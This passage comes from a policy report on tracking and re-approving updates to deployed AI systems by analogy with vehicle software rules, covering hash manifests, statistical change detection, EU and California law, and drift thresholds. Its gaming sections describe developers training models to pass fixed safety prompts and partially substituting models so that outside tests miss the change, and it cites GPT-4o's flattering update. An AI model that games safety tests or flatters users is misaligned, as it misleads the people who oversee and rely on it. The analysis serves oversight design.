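A provider could use the same technique for a whole deployed system. It would write a manifest, a list of every component that affects the model's behaviour, and calculate a hash for each one. It would then join these hashes in a fixed order and hash the result:

$$\text{ID} = H\big(H(w)\,\|\,H(p)\,\|\,H(s)\,\|\,H(c)\,\|\,H(r)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $w$ the weights, $p$ the settings for numerical precision, $s$ the system prompt, $c$ the safety classifiers and $r$ the routing rules. The symbol $\|$ joins two strings end to end. The table shows what happens if the provider adds one sentence to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. The hashes are invented, and real ones would be much longer.

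| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Numerical precision | 04aa | 04aa |
| System prompt | b83f | 19d2 |
| Safety classifiers | e650 | e650 |
| Routing rules | 2f97 | 2f97 |
| **Identifier for the whole system** | **5ad1** | **c40e** |

If every API response and chatbot conversation carried the last line, a user could see that the system had changed. The component hashes would show that the change was in the system prompt without revealing the prompt's text. (If a component has only a few possible values, such as precision, an outsider could hash each one and see which matches. The provider can prevent this by adding a secret random string before hashing.) The safety report would list the identifier of the system that the company tested, and anyone could compare it with the identifier in a response.

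Under this scheme, GPT-4o would have received a new identifier in April 2025 when OpenAI began rolling out its update on the Thursday, and another when OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday night. If OpenAI had then restored every component exactly, the model would have had its original identifier again. Users reporting strange behaviour that weekend could have quoted the identifier along with the conversation.

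However, correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt changes the hash as completely as replacing the weights does. If a regulator required new safety tests for every new hash, companies would be testing constantly or would avoid making small repairs. The vehicle rules address this by keeping the exact record in the register and changing the RXSWIN only when the approval has to change. An AI rule could do the same by pairing the hash with a second number that links the system to its safety evidence. After a spelling correction, the system would get a new hash but keep its evidence number.

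Someone would still have to decide which components belong in the manifest. The list would probably be fairly long, since in the cases from 2025 and 2026 Anthropic changed Claude's performance through its system prompt, its default reasoning effort and the way it cleared old reasoning. As one part of a three-part proposal for triggering disclosure and new tests, Abraham and Bucknall would require disclosure of changes anywhere in the system layer, including the tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces for the model). A regulator could reasonably leave out billing software and website design.

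Some components fit the scheme badly. A model that searches the web can give a different answer every day without the provider changing anything, so the manifest could record the search tool and its settings but not what the tool finds. Memory features add text that is different for each user. Providers also run several versions at once, for A/B tests or on different chips, so a service would often have several valid identifiers, which is manageable if each response carries the identifier of the version that produced it.

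The vehicle practice of using a separate identifier for each regulation would only partly carry over to AI models. A provider could have one identifier for its evidence on cyberattacks and another for its evidence on child safety. Changing a classifier that screens only for cyberattacks would then not change the child safety identifier. But both identifiers would cover the weights, which affect everything the model does, so any further training would change every identifier. Cars have this problem when one control unit serves several functions, whereas for AI models it is the normal case.

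### Detecting unannounced changes

A manifest would not have reliably revealed the three faults that affected Claude in 2025. One was a compiler error, and few people would have thought to list the compiler. Outsiders have to examine the model's answers to find changes that the provider has missed or hidden.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2025), treat this as a comparison between two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the API many times, and gets a second set of answers from a reference, such as a copy of the published weights running on the tester's own computer. If the API serves the same model, both sets come from the same probability distribution. The test measures the distance between the two distributions with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

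$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $P$ is the reference distribution and $Q$ is the API's. The answers $x$ and $x'$ come from the reference, and $y$ and $y'$ come from the API. The function $k$ measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are, for example by counting the positions where they match, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. If the distributions are identical, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, so the result is zero.

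If a prompt allows only yes or no, the reference might answer yes 70% of the time and the API 60%. Two answers from the reference then match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, two from the API with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.54. The statistic is $0.58 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.54 = 0.02$.

Real samples give a value different from zero even if nothing has changed. The tester can account for this by mixing the two sets of answers, dividing them at random many times, and checking how often a random division gives a gap as large as the real one. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the tester reports a difference.

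With only the yes-or-no prompt, a tester would need about 350 answers from each source for an 80% chance of detecting the shift from 70% to 60%. Longer answers and many different prompts provide far more information. Gao, Liang and Guestrin detected a typical distortion, such as quantization, about 77% of the time with an average of ten samples per prompt. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services that hosted Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those produced by Meta's published weights.

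A test with 25 prompts and ten 50-token answers to each uses 12,500 tokens, which cost about 13 cents at $10 per million. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Repeating the test every hour would cost about $1,100 a year for each model and host, and much more for models that produce long reasoning before they answer. Chauvin and colleagues, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2026), reduce the cost by about a factor of a thousand. Some APIs report the probability that the model assigned to each possible next token, so a tester can read these numbers instead of estimating them from hundreds of answers. The method needs only one token of output per request and can detect a single step of further training. Many APIs don't provide these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), also by Chauvin and colleagues, describes a method that needs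 only the output text. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model's weights can change the answer.

Changes that affect only some requests are much harder to detect. If a fraction $\lambda$ of requests goes to a different model, the difference between the distributions shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ and the squared statistic by $\lambda^2$. In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error, $\lambda$ was 0.16, so $\lambda^2$ was about 0.026. A tester would have needed roughly 39 times as many answers to detect it as to detect a fault that affected every request. Cai and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that a provider secretly substituting a cheaper model can make text-based tests much less effective by doing so for only part of the traffic.

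A daily test with a 5% false positive rate would also raise about 18 false alarms a year for each model. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would cut that to about one every three years, but the test would miss more small changes. Even a correct alarm may be unimportant, because moving a model to a different type of chip can shift its probabilities slightly without making any answer worse. It makes sense to treat an alarm as a reason to ask the provider for its change log, not as evidence of harm.

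Closed models have no published weights, so the tester can only compare the API's answers with its earlier ones. This can show that the system has changed since March, but not whether the March version was the one in the safety report. Testing may also breach a contract. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either outright, as Cohere does, or through clauses on competing products that might cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports gave benchmarking as one of the reasons. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

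### Verifying what the provider reports

Providers write their own identifiers, so an AI company could put the approved identifier on every response while running a different model. A car manufacturer could similarly misreport an RXSWIN, which it chooses and stores in a car it designed. But an authority can take the car to a laboratory and examine the files, whereas the AI model stays on the company's servers.

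Publishing a hash commits a provider to a specific claim about which file it is running, though it does not prove that the claim is true. If a provider publishes the hash of its system prompt in March, it cannot pass off a different prompt as the March version in October, because the hash would not match. Publishing each new identifier in a log that nobody can edit would extend this to the system's entire history. A provider that lied about a version would have to do so when it published the identifier, and investigators could later check that identifier against the provider's internal records.

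Attestation goes further by using processors that can hash the software they load and sign the hash with a key the chip's maker built into the hardware. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with the published manifest, so they have to trust the chip maker but no longer have to take the provider's word. The customer's encrypted connection must end inside the protected part of the chip, or the provider could show a genuine signed hash from one machine and answer from another. Cai and colleagues see attestation as a promising way to prove which model a service runs, but it can slow the service down and providers would have to agree to it. It would also be harder to arrange for a system that spreads each request across a router, several classifiers and many chips.

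The remaining option is to give auditors access to the servers. They could then recalculate the hashes, compare them with the public log, and look for components missing from the manifest, since neither a hash nor a signed certificate can reveal these. Regulation 156 already gives authorities this kind of access to the register and requires them to audit the company's update procedures as a whole. For AI, auditors could start by choosing a sample of recent responses without warning and asking the company to show which files produced each one.

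## Deciding which changes need a new assessment

Correcting a spelling mistake and changing the braking strategy both give a software file a new hash, but only the braking change should require new laboratory tests. Regulators therefore need a re-approval trigger, a rule for which changes require a new assessment or approval. UN Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to compare each update with the evidence behind the existing approval, and lets the authority decide what to do about any mismatch. The AI rules mostly rely on words such as "substantial" or "material" and leave companies to interpret them.

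### The impact test in UN Regulation 156

A manufacturer must have a procedure for working out what each update will affect, and must record the result. Under the United Nations text, it must identify the other systems that depend on the one it is updating. It then checks whether the update alters any parameter that defines an approved system or that the authority relied on in approving it, and whether the update adds, alters or enables any function that was absent or switched off when the authority approved the vehicle.

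When a manufacturer changes a function, it has to consider whether entries in the approval documents need to change, whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification", and whether the change affects the approval in some other way. Suppose a company wants to raise the top speed of a lane-keeping function from 110 to 130 km/h. If the approval file gives 110, an entry has to change. If the laboratory tested the function only up to 110, the results do not cover the new range. The function may be safe at 130, but the change requires a closer look because nobody has shown that yet.

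The reference to functions that were switched off covers a common sales practice in which a car manufacturer builds in the hardware and software for a feature, leaves it disabled, and turns it on later for a fee. The update that enables it may contain very little new code. An AI company does something similar when it tests a model without web access and then gives it a browser.

The manufacturer must also assess whether an update affects any system that no approval mentions but the vehicle needs to operate safely, or changes the vehicle's functions compared with when it was registered. A car may have been registered years after the authority approved its type, so an update can count as a change from the approved design but not from the car as registered, or the other way round.

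The outcome depends on what the manufacturer finds. The examples in this table are illustrative, apart from the steering case, which comes from Zastrow.

| Outcome | When it applies | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | The update does not affect an approval | The manufacturer | A clearer map display |
| Approval confirmed | The authority is satisfied that the changed system still complies | The authority | A renamed component in the documents |
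| Extension of the approval | The changed system complies, but the approval has to cover something new | The authority, with new tests if it wants them | New steering software |
| New approval | The existing approval cannot cover the change | The authority | A self-driving function in a car approved without one |

The authority can also refuse an extension. When it grants one, it gives it a number and informs the other countries that apply the regulation. Regulation 156 supplies the company's procedure, but the regulation for each system sets the technical requirements and usually has its own clause on changes. For example, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance systems, has a section on modifying a vehicle type and extending its approval.

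The manufacturer makes the first decision in every case. This is the procedure's weak point, because an authority cannot rule on an update if the manufacturer has wrongly concluded that it doesn't affect any approval. As a safeguard, the manufacturer must document every update, even a harmless one, recording its purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those are type-approved, and whether it sought approval. The authority can check the manufacturer's procedures at any time, and the certificate for them lasts at most three years.

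An auditor can check a manufacturer's decisions by re-examining a random sample rather than repeating every assessment. Suppose a manufacturer decided that 200 updates did not affect its approvals, and was wrong about 20 of them. An auditor who re-examines 20 of the 200, chosen at random, has about an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the manufacturer recorded only the updates it considered important, the auditor could not draw this sample because the other updates would be missing from the records.

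The rules can also change while a car is in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) includes separate approvals for registered cars, partly for this situation. These approvals would avoid duplicate tests where possible. Without them, an owner might have to wait for a repair while the company proved that an old car met a standard written after it was built.

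### Modified automated driving systems

The impact test works best when engineers can tell which part of a vehicle an update affects. Automated driving makes this harder, and the UN has drafted a separate regulation, Regulation 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. It notified the members of the 1958 treaty of the draft in a notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months of the notice. Governments have already begun preparing to apply it, and a workshop on implementation first met on 15 October.

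The regulation depends less on fixed tests than earlier ones did. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the conditions in which it is designed to work, known as its operational design domain.

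After an update, a laboratory checking a car against a braking standard can measure the stopping distance again and compare it with the limit. With a safety case, someone has to find every claim that depended on the old software and decide whether the evidence still supports it. If the company argued that its cars detect cyclists at night because of a particular camera program, and then replaced that program, the claim needs new evidence even if the car passes every track test. A safety case can cover hazards for which nobody has written a test, but it leaves more to judgement, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same update.

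Some companies now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to choosing when to brake. A Japanese paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, points out that outsiders can see little of how these end-to-end systems make decisions, that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the problems before deciding whether these systems need their own requirements.

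Regulation 156 assumes that a manufacturer can list the functions an update may affect. This is likely to be a problem for end-to-end models, because retraining one on more examples of roadworks could affect everything the car does. The manufacturer would then have to choose between repeating all its tests and using a sample of tests to argue that the rest of the car's behaviour has stayed the same. Developers of large language models face this choice whenever they train a model further.

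In an October 2026 presentation to the UN's AI group, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a manufacturer handles data, model development, testing and changes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would make the quality of the manufacturer's own testing even more important.

China has a blunter rule, under which the subject of an update determines whether it needs approval. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a notice requiring manufacturers of connected vehicles to file over-the-air updates with the ministry and to get the ministry's approval for updates that involve automated driving functions. A company therefore cannot avoid review by arguing that a change to its self-driving software is small, but a trivial correction can need the same approval as a new driving model. China has since published a mandatory safety standard for automated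 driving, GB 44721:2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Triggers in AI law

The EU AI Act has the closest equivalent to the vehicle rules. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

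Ferrario and Hatherley interpret this as a rule about identity. An updated system legally counts as the one the provider assessed until a substantial modification occurs, after which it counts as a new system. Much can change without counting as a substantial modification, as in their stroke example, where the retrained system still met every requirement.

The definition covers an AI system, not just a model, so a changed system prompt could count. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and adds an instruction to prefer candidates without gaps in their employment. The model's weights stay the same, but the instruction could easily put mothers at a disadvantage, and the company would have to consider whether the program still met the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It therefore decides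 both whether a modification is substantial and whether the modified system passes, whereas a carmaker must leave the second decision to an authority.

Regulators have little experience applying the definition. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

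General-purpose models come under different rules, which have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission's guidelines on these rules deal with a company that takes another developer's model and changes it. This company, called a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of a general-purpose model in its own right if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original:

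$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

If the original model took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, the modifier would have to use more than $10^{25}$ to cross the threshold. A company that fine-tunes the model with $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, 0.01% of the original amount, stays far below it, even if the fine-tuning trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The test is easy to apply, and it spares thousands of small companies from paperwork meant for large developers. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. Changing a system prompt, for example, uses no training compute, so it can never cross the threshold.

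The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission intends to interpret the Act. They take the opposite approach to changes made by the original developer. If the developer trains its model further, before or after release, they still treat it as the same model. This prevents a developer from escaping its duties by renaming a model, but the developer then needs another rule for deciding when to repeat its risk assessment.

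The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, provides one. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta has declined. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined".

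The code gives examples of events that could require a company to update its report on a model. The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools may change, for instance through more training or more computing power per answer. People may start to use it in a very different way. There may have been a serious incident, or researchers may have found that the original tests were unreliable. The last two can require an update even if the company has changed nothing, which is an improvement on a rule that covers only modifications. If a deliberate change requires an updated report, the company must finish the risk assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

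A new system prompt would require an updated report only if it weakened the case that the model is safe. An instruction that let the model carry out long computer tasks without asking for permission might do so, but an instruction to write shorter answers normally would not.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a simpler trigger. The law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model of this kind or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report.

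Once a company publishes its criterion, outsiders can check whether the company follows it. But each company writes its own criterion and has an obvious reason to make it lenient. SB 53 also refers to versions of a model, and a developer could reasonably argue that a system prompt is not part of the model. The law is therefore unlikely to cover a changed prompt unless the developer chooses to include prompts in its criterion.

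Abraham and Bucknall complain that terms like "material change" and "substantial modification" rarely come with thresholds for behaviour. Six of the nine companies they studied already document substantial new evaluations for major releases, so the vagueness matters most for updates between them. Vague terms do let a regulator cover kinds of update that nobody had thought of when the law was written. UN Regulation 156 has some vague wording too, but an assessor can compare the update with a particular file and test results. An AI regulator often has no agreed file for this comparison.

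### Proposals for AI updates

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A capability trigger would require a full new evaluation if an update moved the model's benchmark scores by more than a fixed amount, significantly changed how often it refused requests in a fixed safety test, or gave it a new dangerous ability. A drift trigger would require only updated documentation. A tester would send the model a large set of prompts and measure how much its answers had changed overall, for example whether it still followed instructions to reply in a particular format. A component trigger would require the company to log, within a fixed period, any change to system components such as prompts, classifiers, routing or tools, even if the system's behaviour had not changed.

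The component trigger is the most practical of these. The company knows when it has edited a system prompt, so it doesn't have to measure or predict anything. The other two require tests after every update to find out whether a larger round of tests is necessary. That is reasonable if the first round is quick and automatic. Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and leave open how large a shift should require a new assessment.

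In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society proposes matching the level of assessment to the type of update. Updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring the model to new platforms would require a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none. Regulators would encourage updates that improve safety. The Future Society sees a precedent in the EU code, which already allows a lighter process for some models that a company has safely derived from other models.

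A company can apply these tiers before running any tests, because they depend on the update's purpose. But an update can have unintended effects. Anthropic's instruction for Claude Code to write shorter answers was a minor style change, but it lowered a test score by 3%. The tiers would probably have exempted it, and a full capability assessment would have been excessive. A log entry under the component trigger would at least have given outside developers a date to compare with their own results.

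The tiers also treat safety updates as low risk, although a change meant to improve safety can make a model worse. A stricter classifier that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent might also stop it from telling a nurse which drugs are dangerous to combine. The company should be able to release the stricter version quickly, but someone still needs to test what else it blocks.

The two proposals would work better together. A company can use the type of update to decide how much testing to do before release, then reclassify the update if the measured change in behaviour is surprising. The Future Society seems to accept the need for something like this, since it warns that significant jumps in capability could otherwise get through without proper review, and recommends monitoring how updates affect behaviour over time.

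A third approach is to judge an update by its legal effect. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "material-model-change trigger" for AI used by US government agencies, which reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them high-impact. An agency would have to follow a legal procedure when an update amounts to amending the rule the system applies. Suppose an agency uses a model to decide which benefit claims need extra proof, and after an update the model requires extra proof from everyone who is self-employed. The model might be more accurate, but the agency has in effect introduced a new requirement, and people should have the same chance to object as if officials had written it down. The trigger would not transfer directly to private chatbot companies, which have no comparable rule to amend.

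### The GPT-4o update under each rule

The table applies each rule to the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, although most of the rules did not exist or did not apply at the time. This update is a useful test because OpenAI expected it to be subtle, but it turned out to be serious. The last column shows how each rule would treat a changed system prompt, such as the one OpenAI used as an emergency fix.

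| Rule | The GPT-4o update | A changed system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156, by analogy | New tests, if the approval covered how the model treats users | A recorded assessment every time, and new tests only if the change affects the approval |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | No for ChatGPT as a general chatbot; possibly for a high-risk system built on GPT-4o | Yes, if it was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose, in a high-risk system |
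| EU compute test | No, because OpenAI was the original developer | No |
| EU Code of Practice, model report update | Doubtful before release; more likely after the complaints | Only if it undermines the safety justification |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, since OpenAI considered the change subtle | Probably not |
| Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers | Probably the drift trigger, which requires updated documentation | Yes, a log entry every time |
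| The Future Society's tiers | Full assessment if better use of memory counts as a new feature; otherwise simplified or none | Depends on what the new prompt is for |

The entry for the EU code is uncertain because the code concentrates on a few kinds of large-scale risk. One of them is harmful manipulation, but a chatbot that flatters its users fits that category only loosely. An additional problem with SB 53 is that GPT-4o may be below the law's threshold for computing power used in training, and OpenAI has not published how much it used.

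Abraham and Bucknall's capability trigger could easily have missed the update. The model had become too agreeable in ordinary conversations, but it could still have refused dangerous requests as often as before. A large set of everyday prompts would probably have revealed a shift in tone, though under their proposal this would have required only a change to the documentation. The proposal would have required new tests for sycophancy only if the safety test had included something like a user announcing that they had stopped taking their medication.

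A trigger might not have changed much in this case, because OpenAI reviewed the update before releasing it but looked at the wrong things. Its own testers had said that the model felt slightly off. A rule about when to assess a model is useful only if the assessment includes the right tests, or if someone involved is free to look for problems that are not on the list. UN Regulation 156 has the same limitation, but vehicle laboratories have had decades to learn what can go wrong with brakes. For AI models, a new assessment should probably include open-ended testing by people outside the team that built the update, and the company should have to respond to their doubts before release.

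### Cumulative drift

A re-approval trigger, like the rule Ferrario and Hatherley propose for notifying users, has to count small changes that add up. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the harmful requests in a fixed test when the company carries out its full safety assessment. Each later update lowers the refusal rate by one percentage point, and a fall of three points triggers a new assessment.

| Version | Refusals | Fall since the previous version | Fall since the last assessed version |
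|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed version | 98% | – | – |
| First update | 97% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second update | 96% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Third update | 95% | 1 point | 3 points: new assessment |

If the company compares each version with the previous one, the trigger never applies, however far refusals fall in total. The trigger does apply at the third update if the company compares each version with the last one it assessed. By then the model answers five harmful requests in a hundred instead of two. This 2.5-fold increase describes the danger better than a fall in refusals from 98% to 95%.

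Under UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer considering whether an update adds or enables a function must compare the result with the vehicle "when the vehicle was type approved". This is safer than comparing it with the previous month's software.

Drift can also occur through the assessments themselves. Suppose the company carries out the new assessment, accepts 95%, and makes that the new starting point. The next trigger is then at 92%. Two assessments that each approved a modest decline would leave the model answering eight harmful requests in a hundred, four times as many as at the beginning. A fixed minimum prevents this. With a minimum of 94%, the company could accept the third update but not a fifth that lowered the refusal rate to 93%.

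Vehicle approval sets many minimum standards. For example, a car has to meet the braking standard after an update, no matter how its brakes performed before. AI developers mostly set their own minimum standards and can revise them, so a trigger based on relative change protects less well for AI models than it would for cars.

The size of the test also matters, because a model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of refusing each request, both before and after an update. With a test of 100 prompts, its score would fall by three percentage points or more about one time in ten, just by chance. With 1,000 prompts, this would almost never happen. A company with a small test would either waste time on false alarms or start ignoring them.

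A single average can hide a serious problem even in a large test. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts are about self-harm, and an update reduces refusals on those from 98% to 60% without affecting the rest. The model now gives 19 more harmful answers, but the overall score falls by only 1.9 points, so the trigger does not apply. The company would need separate thresholds for the most serious categories, and enough prompts in each category to measure them. It would also need to watch for rising refusals, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on this test.

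### Gaming and the cost of low thresholds

A fixed test becomes less informative once a company knows the result has consequences. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and call it a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it as a target. For example, a developer could train its model to refuse the exact prompts in the safety test while the model became more willing to answer similar requests worded differently.

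Engineers who repeatedly keep the model versions that score well on one set of prompts will end up with a model that is unusually good at that set, even if they don't intend to cheat. Carmakers have cheated deliberately. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly and giving qualified outsiders some that the company never sees, although they accept that this would only reduce the problem. When the prompts change, the company can no longer tell whether a lower score comes from the model or from harder prompts. It can solve this by keeping the last assessed version available and running it and the current one on every new set. This costs more, but it keeps the baseline for measuring drift.

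Companies can also influence how a rule classifies an update. Under The Future Society's tiers, a developer might call a new ability a minor performance improvement. Under a rule that lists components, it might move a change to a part of the system that isn't listed. The best defence is probably a record like the one UN Regulation 156 requires, in which the manufacturer states for every update whether it affects an approved system and whether the company sought approval. A company that has to write "this update does not affect any safety result" for each release risks an auditor later finding that the statement is false.

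Thresholds that are too low cause different problems, including the workload of frequent assessments. The Future Society judged that 61.1% of 143 changelog entries, or about 87, could increase systemic risk. The kinds of change it counted are nearly the same as those that would require a comprehensive assessment under its own tiers. If each of these entries required one, the five developers would each have had to complete roughly one comprehensive assessment a month, or slightly more, over the sixteen months covered. Changelogs also leave out many smaller changes.

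If each assessment took two weeks, a developer would spend about half its time with an update waiting for approval, so it would probably combine many changes into a few large releases. Larger releases are harder to test and to understand when something goes wrong. OpenAI's April update combined several changes, and the company could not be sure afterward which ones had caused the sycophancy.

Waiting for an assessment can also keep a dangerous version in use. If every new system prompt had required an assessment first, OpenAI could not have changed GPT-4o's prompt so quickly, and users would have had the flattering version for longer. A sensible rule would let a company release an urgent safety fix immediately if it logs the change at once and assesses it soon afterwards. The deadline for that assessment has to be short, or companies will describe ordinary updates as urgent.

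A company returning to a version that has already passed its assessment should only need to record the change. If it restores the old weights but keeps a newer prompt, classifier or set of tools, it should need a new assessment, because nobody has tested that combination.

The cost also depends on how much of an assessment a company has to repeat. A carmaker that changes its steering software does not have to crash-test the car again. AI developers can save effort in the same way when they change a single-purpose classifier, but not when they train the model further. After further training, they could run short tests across all the important risks, then detailed tests wherever the results have changed. This would cost much less than a full assessment each time, but it would miss any problem the short tests did not cover. That is a good reason to also require full assessments at regular intervals,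 as the EU code does with its six-monthly reports.

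## Approving changes in advance

Even with a good re-approval trigger, the regulator has to judge updates one at a time, and a company that improves its model every month will produce many. A regulator can avoid much of this work by approving the company's update procedures, on the theory that a company with sound procedures will usually release sound updates. It can also approve a range of changes in advance and let the company make any change within that range. Vehicle regulators have worked out in detail how to approve procedures, but the best example of approving a range of changes comes from medicine.

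### The software update management system

A carmaker needs a certificate for its software update management system before it can get a vehicle type approved under Regulation 156. To get the certificate, it sends an approval authority documents describing the system and a signed declaration that the necessary processes "are installed and will be maintained", in the words of the United Nations model form. It must then demonstrate those processes to the authority or its testing laboratory.

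The auditors check the version register and the impact test for each update. They also check that the company knows which cars will get the update and whether it suits their last known configuration. If a garage has replaced a car's brake controller, for example, that car may need a different file from other cars. The company must also show that it tests its code properly and that nobody can easily tamper with an update before or during delivery.

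For each update, the company records the configuration before and after, the target vehicles, and confirmation that the update passed its tests and will install safely. Authorities can ask for the software register and the list of target vehicles during market surveillance, recalls and roadworthiness inspections. Anything the company opened for inspection at approval must stay available for at least ten years after production of that vehicle type ends.

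The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority renews it after a new assessment. If the company changes its procedures in a way that affects the certificate, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to check again. The authority can withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements.

Under the United Nations text, existing vehicle approvals stay valid when a certificate expires, but the clause that protects them mentions only expiry, so the effect of withdrawing a certificate is less clear. A company without a certificate cannot apply for approval of a new vehicle type, because the application must include one. Cars already on the road are a harder case, because if withdrawal stopped all updates to them, their owners would also lose security fixes.

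A manufacturer can get its certificate from one country's authority and its vehicle approval from another's. Germany reported a case in which this caused problems with assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In May 2026, Germany and four other countries proposed that an authority should refuse a vehicle approval unless it had issued the certificate itself (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155 and R156*, 2026). Industry associations objected that the certificate covers a whole company and that large carmakers use several authorities (GlobalAutoRegs, *EV and Hydrogen Fuel-Cell Vehicle Retrofits*). Germany's concern seems more serious, because Regulation 156 gives the power to withdraw a certificate to the authority that granted it. An authority that discovers bad procedures while approving a car may therefore have to persuade another country to act.

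The regulation also sets requirements for the vehicle, because a company certificate does not prove that a particular car can install an update safely. The authority tests a sample vehicle against these requirements. The manufacturer must protect updates against forgery and alteration. If an over-the-air update fails halfway, the car must either return to the previous version or enter a safe state. It may start installing only if it has enough power to finish or recover. If installing an update while driving could be dangerous, the manufacturer must prevent anyone from driving the car until the installation finishes. The owner must be able to find out beforehand what the update is for, which functions it changes and how long it will take, and afterwards whether it worked.

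### An audited update system for AI

Much of this would also apply to an AI company. Instead of target vehicles, the company would list the products, cloud hosts and types of chip that will run the new version, and confirm that the version works on each. This check would have covered the setups where two of the faults that made Claude worse in August 2025 occurred, although the faults were subtle enough that it could have missed them.

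The rule about driving also has a counterpart for AI agents, which may work on one task for hours. If the provider swaps the model halfway through, the new version has to finish work that the old one started. The provider could avoid this by running each task to the end on the version that started it. Returning to an earlier version should be easier for an AI model than for a car, because the provider controls the servers and can keep the old files ready.

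A company with good procedures can pass an audit and still release a bad update. A bug in how Anthropic's Claude Code cleared old reasoning got past human and AI reviewers, several kinds of automated test and the company's own staff. An auditor would probably have approved of all those checks. A certificate is evidence that a company is careful, and a careful company's updates are less likely to be harmful, but somebody still has to test them.

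### Safety frameworks compared with an audited system

AI developers already publish safety frameworks, which resemble the description of a management system. A framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for, when it will test, and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve of these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe some form of oversight and a way of updating the policy, but only nine cover how often the company will evaluate its models.

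The main difference from Regulation 156 is that each developer writes its own requirements, and no authority has to approve them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, so a commitment is legally binding while it is in the text. But a developer can change the text, and then has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification. The EU's code of practice asks for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and signatories must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

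*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much a reader can learn about such changes from the developers' own explanations. It covers 43 framework texts from twelve developers, along with their changelogs and announcements. Seven of the developers had published more than one version. Zhu broke the frameworks into individual commitments and traced 710 of them, including new ones, across twelve revisions.

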